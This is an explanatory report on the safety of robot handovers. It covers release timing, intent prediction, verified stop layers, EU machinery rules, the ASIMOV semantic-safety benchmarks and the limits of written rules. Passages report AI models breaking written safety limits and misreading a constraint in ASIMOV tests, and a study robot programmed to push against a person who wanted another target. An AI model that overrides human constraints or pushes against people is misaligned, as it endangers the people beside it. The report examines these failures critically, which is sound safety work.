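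The full version acted correctly in 93% of trials, compared with 82% without the yielding arms and 54% without the sense of touch. In one trial, a participant gave two brief tugs that peaked at 3.8 newtons, the same as the final pull, so a force threshold alone could not have distinguished the tugs from the pull. The robot held on through the tugs, which lasted about 0.2 seconds, and let go when the pull continued for about 1.5 seconds.

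A fixed rule that uses both force and duration could have been enough. One example is "open if the pull toward the person stays above 3 newtons for one second," which an engineer could easily write and test. None of these three experiments compared its method with such a rule. They are good evidence against deciding from the force at a single instant, but they don't show that the robot needs a learned model.

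The humanoid's network learned its release timing from examples that followed something close to a fixed rule. While Marra and colleagues collected these examples, participants said aloud when they had begun to pull in earnest, and a human operator opened the robot's hands about a second later.

The full version's errors matter more for safety than its overall score. In six of its seven failed trials, it let go when it should have held on, including four of the ten trials with brief tugs. The test was sometimes unfair, since at least one participant's "brief" tug lasted around 2 seconds, which is hard to distinguish from taking the box. All ten participants still rated this version the safest of the three. But dropping a box is usually only an inconvenience, whereas dropping a knife could injure someone.

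The robot was also slow, releasing the object a median of 1.7 seconds after the pull began, while people complete the whole transfer in about half a second. Khanna and colleagues trained a network on their recordings of human handovers and tested it on a robot with 20 people. With the object used in training, the network detected a take sooner than either a pull threshold or a load threshold, and 95% of participants ranked its release as the most natural. Waiting longer gives the robot more evidence and makes a false release less likely, but the person has to keep pulling in the meantime.

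### When the robot is the one taking the object

A robot that receives an object has to judge from a distance whether the person is offering the object or just moving it, because it can't wait for a pull as its cue. A false trigger occurs when a robot starts to take or release an object but the person did not intend a handoff.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction*, tried to reduce false triggers by using two cues: where the person is looking, and whether the object is approaching the robot. They trained their system on a collection of 5,000 videos called Hand2Bot, more than half of which they generated artificially. A camera at the base of the robot arm watches the person's face and upper body from about 2 metres away, and the software calculates an intention score

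S = σ(1.0 × g + 2.5 × v)

Here g is the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the person is looking at the handover, and v is the object's approach speed in metres per second. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The arm starts to reach when the score is at least 0.80.

A score of 0.80 requires the sum in the brackets to be at least 1.39. If the person is clearly looking the right way (g = 1), the object only has to approach at about 0.15 metres per second. A look alone gives a score of 0.73, so the arm doesn't move. But an object that approaches at about 0.55 metres per second is enough even if the person isn't looking at all. A worker who swung a knife past the robot at that speed while reading a label could make the arm move.

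In trials with a real arm, the robot recognised 54 of 60 intended handoffs. For example, it reached in all ten attempts with a box, but in only seven of ten with objects it had not seen in training. When people made movements that were not offers, it wrongly reached in 2 of 30 trials, compared with 25 of 30 without the intention score.

Sun and colleagues also tested the cues separately on recorded videos:

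| Cues in the score | Accuracy | Non-offers mistaken for offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.7% | 95.5% |
| Object motion only | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Gaze only | 86.4% | 31.8% |
| Gaze and object motion | 90.0% | 13.6% |

The first row explains why accuracy is a misleading measure here. A robot that reaches for nearly everything still gets 72.7% right, presumably because most of the videos showed real offers. The last column is more relevant to safety, and most of the improvement in it comes from gaze. (With the weights given above, gaze alone can never produce a score of 0.80, so the gaze-only test must have used a different scale or threshold.)

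Gaze is useful because people tend to look at whoever they are giving something to, but they also look at robots for other reasons. A worker who is nervous about the arm may glance at it every time she moves the knife, which would tend to make the score too high. The score would tend to be too low for a colleague who trusts the arm and holds out a tool without looking up.

### A threshold on better evidence

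The Hand2Bot system models intent by inferring a person's next action from gaze and motion, but it also relies on a fixed threshold. Its designers chose two weights and a limit in advance, and the robot applies them to everybody. When the limit was 0.60, among the values they considered, the system misclassified 72.5% of video frames without an offer as offers. This rate fell to 13.6% at 0.80 and 9.8% at 0.90, but at 0.90 the robot often missed real offers.

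Designers of pull thresholds face the same compromise between acting too readily and not acting at all. Every method in this section eventually compares a measurement with a limit, because a gripper has to either open or stay closed. The good methods use a measurement that differs clearly between a person who is taking or offering the object and one who isn't. The duration of a pull, the resistance to probing and the direction of someone's gaze distinguish the two more reliably than the force at a single instant, which is often similar in both cases.

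One feature of the Hand2Bot score makes it less safe than it could be. People look away briefly, and hands sometimes hide the object from the camera, so the raw score jumps about. To prevent the robot from hesitating, the system uses the highest score so far:

Ŝ(t) = max(Ŝ(t − 1), S(t))

The score the robot acts on can never fall. Suppose the worker looks toward the arm and starts to hand the knife back at 0.2 metres per second. The score reaches 0.82 and the arm sets off. She then notices that the blade is still out, pulls the knife back and looks down to retract it. The raw score drops to 0.5 or below, but the robot is still acting on 0.82, so the score does not stop the arm from continuing toward her hand while she retracts the blade.

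The rule also preserves mistakes, because the formula has no reset after an error pushes the score over the limit. If there were a 1% chance of such a random error in any given second, the chance of at least one in a minute would be about 45%. A designer would have to add a reset between tasks.

Both problems have simple remedies. Averaging the score over half a second would smooth out brief interruptions without letting them affect it permanently. The designer could also add a second, lower limit, so that the arm sets off at 0.80 but stops if the score falls below 0.60, which would let a person withdraw an offer.

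### What 2 in 30 means

Two false triggers in 30 trials is about 7%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The improvement over 25 in 30 is too large to be chance, but the robot in that comparison had no way to check for an offer, so the result doesn't show that the score is better than a well-chosen rule. The obvious alternative is a pedal or a spoken command, which would rarely trigger falsely and would work wherever the person was looking.

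The trials also contained twice as many offers as other movements. At a real bench, a worker might move things near the robot 20 times for every time she offers it something. At the rates in the trials, the robot would then make about 0.9 correct reaches and 1.3 false ones per offer, so more than half of its reaches would be mistakes.

Sun and colleagues counted false triggers, not injuries, and did not run a formal user study. Whether a false trigger hurts anyone depends on what the arm does next. If the arm moves slowly, stops when the person's hand is in the way and can't grip hard, a false trigger is mostly a nuisance. So is a missed offer, since the person keeps the object. When a robot hands someone an open knife, either mistake can do harm.

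## Does predicting people's movements make robots safer, and what if the prediction is wrong?

A robot that predicts where a person's hand is going can keep out of the way, which saves time and tends to leave more room between them. Some predictions will be wrong, and then the person's safety depends on whatever else can stop the robot's arm.

### From a moving hand to a planned path

To predict a reach, the robot starts with a list of places the hand might be going. At the packing bench there might be two: the knife in the robot's gripper and a roll of tape beside it. The robot gives each target a starting probability, for example from how often the worker has reached for it before. It also needs a model of how a hand moves toward each one. Whenever the camera supplies a new hand position, the robot works out how well the latest movement fits each target and updates the probabilities with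 Bayes' rule:

P(g | m) = P(m | g) × P(g) / P(m)

Here g is a target and m is the movement. P(g) is the target's probability before the movement, and P(m | g) is how likely the movement would be if she were heading for g. P(m) is the sum of P(m | g) × P(g) over all targets.

Suppose the software sorts each tenth of a second of movement into one of three directions, with these probabilities:

| Movement | If she wants the knife | If she wants the tape |
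|---|---|---|
| Toward the knife | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Toward the tape | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Any other direction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worker takes the tape three times as often as the knife, so the knife starts at 25%. Her hand then moves toward the knife, and its probability becomes

0.7 × 0.25 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.54

A second movement in the same direction raises it to 80%, and a third to 93%.

The robot then predicts how her hand will move along the likely routes and plans the arm's path around them. In a handoff, the arm should stay clear of her hand if she wants the tape, but it has to move to meet her hand if she wants the knife. A cautious planner keeps the arm out of the route to the tape until her hand is very unlikely to be there. Bajcsy's 2022 Berkeley dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, uses a 1% probability threshold in examples with pedestrians.

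In the packing-bench example, the probability that she is reaching for the tape falls below 1% after five movements toward the knife, which take half a second. If her hand averages half a metre per second, it has by then covered 25 of the 40 centimetres to the gripper, leaving the robot little time to act on the prediction.

A robot can also infer a person's intent through touch. *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent*, by Rysbek, Li and colleagues, describes a person and a robot arm carrying a 2.1-kilogram tray to one of three places, with the robot inferring the person's target from force, position and speed. The recogniser classified 93.5% of the test data correctly, although that data came from only six trials by two people. When the robot is following the person's lead, it collects readings for a while before picking the most likely target, rather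 than acting on a single reading.

### Safety, speed and comfort

The experiment that later work often starts from dates from 2015. Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah, at MIT, had 20 people share an assembly task with a robot arm. In one condition, the arm planned its path around the space it expected the person to use. In the other, it took the direct path and relied on slowing or stopping when the person came close. Anticipating the person changed the results as follows:

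| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 5.6% shorter |
| Time when both were moving at once | 19.9% longer |
| Person's idle time | 3.0% shorter |
| Robot's idle time | 17.3% shorter |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

Participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the robot that anticipated them.

Only the last row of the table concerns physical safety, and only indirectly. An arm that always stops in time will not hit anyone, whether they are 20 or 23 centimetres away. The extra distance matters only if the arm stops late or fails to stop, which is very unlikely to happen in a laboratory test with 20 people. The other rows measure efficiency. They are good reasons to buy such a robot, but a factory could get the same 5.6% improvement by running an ordinary arm slightly faster, which would not make it safer.

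Feeling safe is different from being safe, as the usability scores in the blindfolded release experiment showed. A worker who trusts the arm may watch it less.

Workers can get some of that comfort even if the robot doesn't predict their movements. Fraunhofer's *Cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human robot collaboration* describes a projector that draws a line of light around the robot and the part it is about to pick up, at the distance the separation formula requires. The line moves with the robot, so a worker can see where the arm needs room and predict its movements herself. If any part of her body breaks the line, cameras detect the gap and the robot slows or halts.

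Recent handoff experiments have mostly measured whether the robot's predictions were right. In 2026, Sun and colleagues counted false reaches, and Marra and colleagues counted wrong releases. Neither group compared its robot with one that simply stops when a hand comes near, so their results don't show whether prediction prevents injuries.

The tray experiment has the same limitation, but it shows a predictor and a fixed rule working together. Ten people completed 240 trials. The robot acted as a follower in 20 trials and finished normally in 16. In three of the other four, the person had mixed up the targets, and in the fourth, the person pushed too weakly for the robot to recognise the direction.

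In another 90 trials, the robot was programmed to reach its own target even if the person disagreed. It succeeded in 78 and failed in 4. In the remaining 8, it slowed down and gave up because the force between it and the person had passed a fixed limit. That limit works whether or not the robot has predicted the person's target correctly. An intent model protects the person only if the designer has programmed the robot to give way. In these trials, the robot instead pushed harder when it recognised that the person wanted to go elsewhere, which nobody would want from a robot handing over a knife.

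### Confident and wrong

At the packing bench, the robot assigns a 93% probability to the worker wanting the knife. Then a carton starts to slide off the far side of the bench, and she reaches quickly across the arm's path to catch it. The carton isn't on the robot's list, so the robot classifies the movement as "any other direction", which has a probability of 0.1 whether she wants the knife or the tape. Because the movement is equally likely in both cases, Bayes' rule leaves the estimate for the knife at 93%, and the robot keeps advancing with the blade.

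The calculation is correct, but it only compares the listed targets with each other. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, even when none of them explains what she is doing. Adding the carton to the list would fix this case, but not the next one the list doesn't cover. Bajcsy's examples include a pedestrian who swerves round spilled coffee and another who walks to a place the robot had not considered.

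Jaime Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The robot keeps track of how well its model has been working as well as which target is likeliest. The model assigns each possible movement a probability

P(m | g, β) = exp(β × Q(m, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(m′, g))

where Q(m, g) scores how useful the movement is for reaching target g, and the sum runs over all possible movements m′. If β is large, the robot expects the person to take the best route almost every time. If β is zero, it regards every movement as equally likely. The robot estimates β from what the person has just done. When she behaves as the model expects, β stays high and the predictions stay narrow. When she doesn't, β falls, the predictions spread out in all directions, and the robot leaves her more room.

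The carton example can use a simplified version of this method. Suppose the robot starts out 95% confident in the table of probabilities above and gives the other 5% to β = 0, under which all three directions are equally likely. Her first three movements, toward the knife, fit the table well and reduce the 5% to 2%. Then she reaches for the carton. Each movement toward it is more than three times as likely under β = 0 as under the table, so the 2% grows to 7%, 19%, 44% and then 72% over four movements. By then, the robot has good reason to stop trusting its forecast that she will reach for the knife.

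In Bajcsy's demonstrations, a robot with β fixed at a high value made confident, inaccurate predictions and collided with the person. A robot with β fixed at a low value makes large detours around someone who is walking in a straight line. A small drone that estimated β avoided a pedestrian even when she turned unexpectedly. Estimating β also lets a robot recover when people move in ways its model did not predict. In a demonstration with two drones and two people, the people began walking around each other. The predictions became more uncertain, and one drone waited until they had passed before finishing its route.

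The weakness of this method is that it needs time. In the carton example, four movements take 0.4 seconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 80 centimetres. Bajcsy also calculated the minimum time a robot would need to learn that a person was heading somewhere it had not modelled. In a bookstore layout, this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers between 1.4 and 4.4 metres in that time. Although hands at a bench differ from pedestrians in a shop, these delays suggest that a confidence estimate is useful for choosing a cautious path but too slow to trigger the stop.

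### Moving only while a safe stop remains

The usual way to combine the two is to let the predictor propose the arm's motion and have a separate safety layer check it. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, described such a layer in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). Their planner learned by trial and error in simulation, so nobody could say in advance what it would propose. The layer guaranteed that the arm would come to a complete stop before a person was within its range. It runs through the same steps many times a second:

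1. The planner proposes the next short piece of motion.
2. The layer adds a braking movement that would bring the arm to rest afterwards.
3. It calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm has stopped, given how fast people can move.
4. If the arm and the person can't meet, the robot carries out the proposed piece. Otherwise it carries out the braking movement that it checked in the previous round.

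The third step doesn't use the predicted target, so it covers a hand going for the knife, the tape or the falling carton. Under the fourth step, the robot never starts a new piece of motion without an approved stop, so it always has one ready. The robot begins at rest, which is safe, and each round preserves that safety for the next.

Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second, each piece of motion lasts 0.1 seconds, and braking takes 0.15 seconds. In that quarter of a second, the worker's hand, moving at 2 metres per second, could travel 50 centimetres toward the arm, and the arm would travel about 9 centimetres. With 10 centimetres added for measurement errors, the layer allows the motion only if the gap is at least 69 centimetres. If her hand is 80 centimetres away, the arm proceeds. If the gap is 65 centimetres at the next check, the arm brakes, even if the predictor assigns a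 100% probability to her reaching for the tape.

A wrong prediction wastes time because the arm sets off in the wrong direction, comes too close to the person, stops and has to start again. If a correct prediction saves half a second and a wrong one loses 3 seconds, the predictor saves time overall as long as it is wrong less than one time in seven. That error rate could be acceptable in a planner, but not in the part of the robot that decides whether to stop.

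The guarantee is a mathematical proof, and it holds only if its assumptions do:

| Assumption | How it could fail at the packing bench |
|---|---|
| The person moves no faster than the assumed limit | She lunges to catch the carton |
| The sensors locate every part of her body that could reach the arm | The carton hides her left hand |
| The arm brakes as quickly as calculated | It is carrying a heavier tool than usual |
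| The checks finish on time and don't share the planner's faults | One overloaded computer runs both |
| A stationary arm is harmless | The gripper is holding an open knife |

The last assumption is the biggest problem for handoffs. The layer in the example would stop the arm correctly, but the worker's hand could still hit the motionless blade at 2 metres per second. The robot also needs a blade guard or a rule about which way the knife points.

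As with separation monitoring, the arm has to stand still while she takes the knife, unless the layer switches to limiting contact force or energy. Prediction still helps because it lets the robot move the arm to a convenient place before she needs the knife.

Designers may be tempted to use the predictor in the third step too, because planning for everything a person could do makes the robot overly cautious. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot using a worst-case forecast has to leave the area. In another, a self-driving car that plans for every possible manoeuvre gives up on merging into a roundabout, even though the other driver is making room.

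Bajcsy's compromise is to use the intent model only to rule out very unlikely movements, and to plan for all the rest. This is safer than planning only for the likeliest target, and it leaves the robot more room to move than planning for everything a person can do. But the safety guarantee then covers only the movements the model has not ruled out, and the model may rule out a hand darting after a carton. That may be a good trade for a drone that keeps a metre or two from pedestrians, but with an open knife 40 centimetres from someone's hand, it is better to accept a timid robot that plans for every possible movement.

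### Learned components as safeguards

The safety layer still has to track where the worker's hands are. Cameras with trained neural networks are good at finding hands, unlike a laser scanner that covers a single horizontal plane. Robot makers disagree most sharply about relying on such a learned detector, because it then performs part of a safety function.

Michael Bearman argued in EHS Today in July 2026 that AI may choose a robot's route, but the system that stops the robot has to follow defined, verifiable logic and work even when the AI is wrong. He compares a chatbot that invents a citation with a 3,000-pound vehicle that misreads an aisle full of workers. MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk* identifies Bearman as chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots.

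David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, is more hopeful in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, from September 2026. Teradyne owns Universal Robots and would sell more robot arms if they needed less space around them. Brandt expects AI to improve the detection of people near a robot and is looking at "making AI responsible for safety with virtual fences", but says the work is moving slowly because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. The fence is the easier part, because a robot can check from its own joint sensors whether it is inside a permitted area, without recognising anybody.

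Sharif's proposal in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) falls between them. Sharif, who co-runs the robot-safety company 3Laws, wants safety zones that grow and shrink as people and robots move, backed by a deterministic "safety kernel" that behaves predictably when the AI fails. This is close to Bearman's position, and it is also the kind of product that 3Laws sells. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes a similar supervisor for Amazon's robots, arguing that the classical standards assume engineers have fully specified a machine's behaviour at design time. Amazon was still developing the supervisor in March.

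The contrast between deterministic and probabilistic systems is less clear than Bearman and Brandt suggest, because relays and scanners fail too, and a performance level is itself a probability of dangerous failure. The stronger argument is that a relay's failure rate is easier to measure than a hand detector's miss rate. Engineers can test thousands of relays, and their failure rate hardly depends on who is standing in front of the robot. A hand detector's miss rate depends on gloves, lighting, tattoos, and how closely the bench resembles its training images.

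The limit quoted earlier for a protective stop was 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. For testing alone to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, engineers would need about 6.8 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take nine months to accumulate those hours, and engineers might have to start again if they retrained the detector.

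Sharif hopes to reduce this burden by combining several different cheap sensors instead of buying expensive certified ones. If two detectors each miss a hand once in a thousand tries, and they fail independently, both miss it once in a million. But if both miss a dark glove on a dark bench, the pair may be barely better than one of them, so the sensors need to work on different principles, such as a camera paired with ultrasound. Automation World reports that Sonair, a sensor company, now offers a safety-certified ultrasonic sensor that detects people at any height, including those who aren't standing upright. Such a sensor can't distinguish a hand reaching for a knife from one reaching for tape, but the safety layer doesn't require that information.

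Keeping the AI out of the safety layer doesn't guarantee safety either. Bearman mentions a New Jersey warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system didn't consider what it was carrying.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most machines, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them concern machine learning. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, one covers safety components that rely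 on machine learning for "ensuring safety functions" and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it means software that keeps learning after the robot enters service, which few manufacturers would allow in a safety function. Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading, in which a model that stopped learning before delivery still counts, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. Intertek sells certification, so it would gain from this reading. But the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also takes the phrase to include AI-based safety systems in general, and the broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a hand detector that has stopped learning can miss a dark glove just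 as easily as one that is still learning.

The words "ensuring safety functions" matter as much for the combined design. If every proposal from a movement predictor must pass a conventional safety layer, the predictor doesn't ensure safety. It therefore probably falls outside these two categories, while a learned hand detector that supplies the worker's position to the safety layer is probably covered. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep prediction out of the safety layer.

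In their *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, four industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the requirement by at least 24 months for the machine-learning categories. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025, arguing that the delay would create more uncertainty and more machines that don't comply with the rules. IBF Solutions reports that the associations dropped the request from their updated paper, published in March 2026, without giving a reason.

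The EU's AI Act was going to directly impose requirements on AI safety components in machines, including rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from those direct requirements. It obliges the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the union confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They also worry that the replacement rules will protect workers less, which is reasonable because nobody has seen the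 final requirements. The two-year gap is a weaker argument against the move itself, because the same amending regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Until the Commission acts, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, found that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared. That standard covers how a company manages quality and doesn't specify how many gloves to test a hand detector on.

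## Which harms depend on a person's purpose, and can written rules cover them?

A robot can hand something over slowly, with a gentle grip and a well-timed release, and still cause an injury. It might hold out a knife blade-first, give a patient somebody else's tablets, or pass a sharp tool to a small child. The force sensor in its wrist would register nothing unusual, because the harm comes from the object and what the person does with it. A verified safety layer would allow all three handoffs, since it only checks whether the arm could reach the person's body.

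People often cite such cases to show that robots must understand what we want. Most of them call for some other piece of information.

| Handoff | What the robot needs to know | Does the person's purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Knife, blade first | Which end is sharp | Rarely, since hardly anyone wants to take the blade |
| Wrong tablets | Who the patient is, what a doctor prescribed, what she has already taken | Rarely |
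| Sharp tool for a child | How old the child is and whether an adult is helping | Sometimes |
| Claw hammer | Whether she wants to drive a nail or pull one out | Yes, but a wrong guess mostly costs time |
| Bottle of bleach | What she is about to mix it with | Yes, because some mixtures give off toxic gas |

Many hospitals catch wrong tablets by scanning the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the packet. This check doesn't require knowing why the patient wants the tablets, and a robot could run it before letting go.

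### Which end to offer

In *LLM-Handover*, Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025) built a robot that uses a large language model to choose its grip. The robot starts from an image of the object and a sentence about what the person will do with it. The language model describes how someone would carry out that task and which part they would hold. Image software locates the parts, a grasp planner proposes several grips, and the language model picks one that leaves free the part the person will hold. The robot then turns the object so that this part points toward the person.

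Of 75 handovers of household objects, 83% succeeded. The rate was 60% for unusual uses, such as opening a jar with a spoon. Fourteen people also compared the robot with an earlier system on seven tasks, and 12 preferred the new one. Participants had to adjust their grip before starting work in 14% of the new system's handovers, compared with 36% of the earlier system's.

Adjusting your grip on a spoon takes a moment, but on an open knife it also moves your fingers next to the edge, so fewer adjustments could well mean fewer cuts. The study did not measure this, and none of its seven tasks involved a knife.

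Tulbure and colleagues also used recorded images to compare four ways of choosing a grip. They counted a grip as correct if it left free the part the person needed.

| How the robot chose its grip | Correct grips |
|---|---|
| Grasp planner alone | 49% |
| Earlier language-model system | 53% |
| Inferred the person's part, then followed a fixed rule to avoid it | 74% |
| Inferred the person's part, then let the language model choose | 79% |

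Most of the improvement comes from identifying the part the person will hold and having the robot grip the object elsewhere. Given that information, a fixed rule does nearly as well as the language model. For ordinary uses, a designer could specify that part in advance, because nearly everybody holds a hammer, a pan or a knife by its handle.

Inferring a person's purpose matters more when they use an object in an unusual way, but in those cases it can also make a sharp object more dangerous. Someone who uses a screwdriver as a hammer may hold the shaft and strike with the handle. In the experiment, the robot's correct grip for that task was on the handle, which left the shaft and tip for the person. If the worker at the packing bench said she wanted to tap a hinge pin into place with the butt of her knife, a robot that reasoned the same way would hold the handle and offer her the blade. Because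 this can happen even when the robot understands her purpose, a rule against presenting a blade to anyone's hand has to outrank the inference.

The robot also offered people mugs upside down, with the handle toward them. It had the right purpose for the mug, drinking, but no rule about keeping it upright.

### Reading the hand, the eyes and the request

Some objects have several ordinary uses, and people hold them differently for each. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, give the example of a claw hammer, which can drive nails or pull them out. Their robot uses an image generator to produce pictures of hands doing the stated task and converts the pictures into three-dimensional hand positions. When the person reaches out, the robot picks the position closest to the shape of her hand and presents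 the object to match.

Twelve people each received five objects this way and five by an earlier method that used a fixed heuristic. They could use the object without adjustment in 16 of 60 handovers with the new method and 6 of 60 with the earlier one. Ten of the 12 thought the new method understood the task better, but the participants' ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly between the methods.

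People still had to adjust their grip, or could not use the object, in 44 of the 60 handovers with the better method. In a separate check, 16 of 140 generated hand positions were unusable, mostly because the software had misaligned the object. For example, it sometimes rotated a phone or stapler 180 degrees, and the same mistake with a knife would swap the handle and the blade.

*Intent-Handover* separates the benefits of knowing the intended use and keeping the gripper away from the receiver's hand. Thirty people took objects from the robot with each feature switched on or off, then rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. Its competence rating fell from 5.8 to 5.0 when it ignored which part of the object they would use, and its safety rating fell from 6.1 to 4.7 when it ignored the clearance around their hand.

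This roughly fits the view that purpose mainly improves the handoff while distance keeps people safe. But with both features off, the safety score fell further, to 3.9, so the intended use seems to have also affected how safe people felt. The robot also calculated the clearance from a prediction of how the person would hold the object. These ratings measure only perceived safety.

With both features on, the robot identified the right object and part in 132 of 150 trials. Most mistakes happened when several objects on the table suited the request. A worker who says "I need to open this" may want a bottle opener and get a knife.

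Combining cues helps a robot identify which object a person wants. In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on cluttered tables that often held two similar objects, such as a red flashlight and a blue one. People viewed the table on a screen while a camera tracked their gaze. The robot chose the right object 48% of the time from its name alone, 83% from gaze alone, and 96% from both together.

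The robot also did better when people told it what they wanted. Its grip was correct in 76% of cases when it had to predict how the person would hold the object, which took about 15 seconds to compute. This rose to 92% when the person said in a few words which part the person or the robot should hold.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. Chen and colleagues list "Give me the knife by its handle" as an example of a request to leave the handle for the person, but it could also mean that the robot should hold the handle. The grammatical rule they describe, in which "give me" marks the robot as the holder, would lead to the second reading and leave the person the blade. A robot with a fixed rule about blades would offer the person the handle under either reading.

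### The ASIMOV tests

Roboticists use the term semantic safety for protection that depends on what objects and situations mean rather than where they are. The ASIMOV benchmarks, from Google DeepMind researchers, test whether AI models have this kind of common sense.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced the second version, which has three parts:

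- 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the likeliest injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help.
- 287 generated videos, about a third of which show someone getting hurt. The model has to recognise the risk and find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
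- 164 images, each with a written limit such as a maximum weight. The model has to point to the objects that the robot may handle.

On average, the leading models of September 2025 correctly identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for whether an action was safe and 66% for how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Two of the three leading models recognised risks far less often in videos than in text. Every model also broke the written limits, at rates from 38.6% to 75%.

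These models are more than a year old, and their successors have probably improved. But the pattern matters for handoffs, because a robot that can identify hot coffee as a danger to a child must also determine whether putting the cup on a low table would reduce the risk.

A written rule doesn't help much if the model misreads the request. In one test, a model was told not to touch anything hot from friction and asked to point to the items that met this constraint. It correctly found the smoking section of a climbing rope, then pointed to it. It had misunderstood in a small way what the user wanted, taking the request to mean that it should find the forbidden items.

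The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 alongside a set of AI models for robots. It tests whether the model planning a robot's task refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Requesting help is probably the most useful of these abilities for a handoff, since a question often takes only a few seconds.

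Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it automatically once the area is clear. The driverless forklift in the Washington State accident also restarted automatically, so a planner that restarts a robot this way has to detect people every time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops work when a person enters is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

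Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks that show a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. Time matters in a handoff too, because an offer that is safe when the arm starts moving may be unsafe two seconds later if a toddler has walked up to the table.

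### Why written rules run out

The claim that no set of rules can anticipate every situation is much older than robotics. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general but the cases they govern are particular, so even a good law sometimes gives the wrong result. His remedy, equity, is to decide the case as the lawmaker would have if present. He compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

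That robots may give knives only to adults is a good general rule, but it fails when a father's scarf is caught in a machine and his ten-year-old daughter asks for a knife to cut him free. Whoever wrote the rule would not want the robot to follow it then.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of rules. He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they are aiming for until they have to choose in a new case.

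The second reason, which is easy to overlook in robotics, is that people who set a rule may not have considered everything it could cover. Suppose two parents tell their household robot not to give their son sharp tools. A carving knife is clearly a sharp tool, but the parents may never have thought about a potato peeler or round-ended scissors. Neither a better camera nor a better estimate of what the boy wants will settle whether they would count these as sharp tools.

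Hart still thought that most cases fall clearly inside or outside a rule, and he criticised sceptics who made too much of the exceptions. A person's hand in front of a moving blade is a clear case, so open texture is a weak argument against a safety rule that covers it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied a related idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long known that contracts leave gaps. The parties can't foresee everything, some terms cost too much to write down, and a court couldn't verify whether others had been met. A robot's reward or instructions have similar gaps. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path, the reward gives it no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker would walk round the vase even though his contract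 doesn't mention it, because he knows what his employer would expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps from shared norms, as people do.

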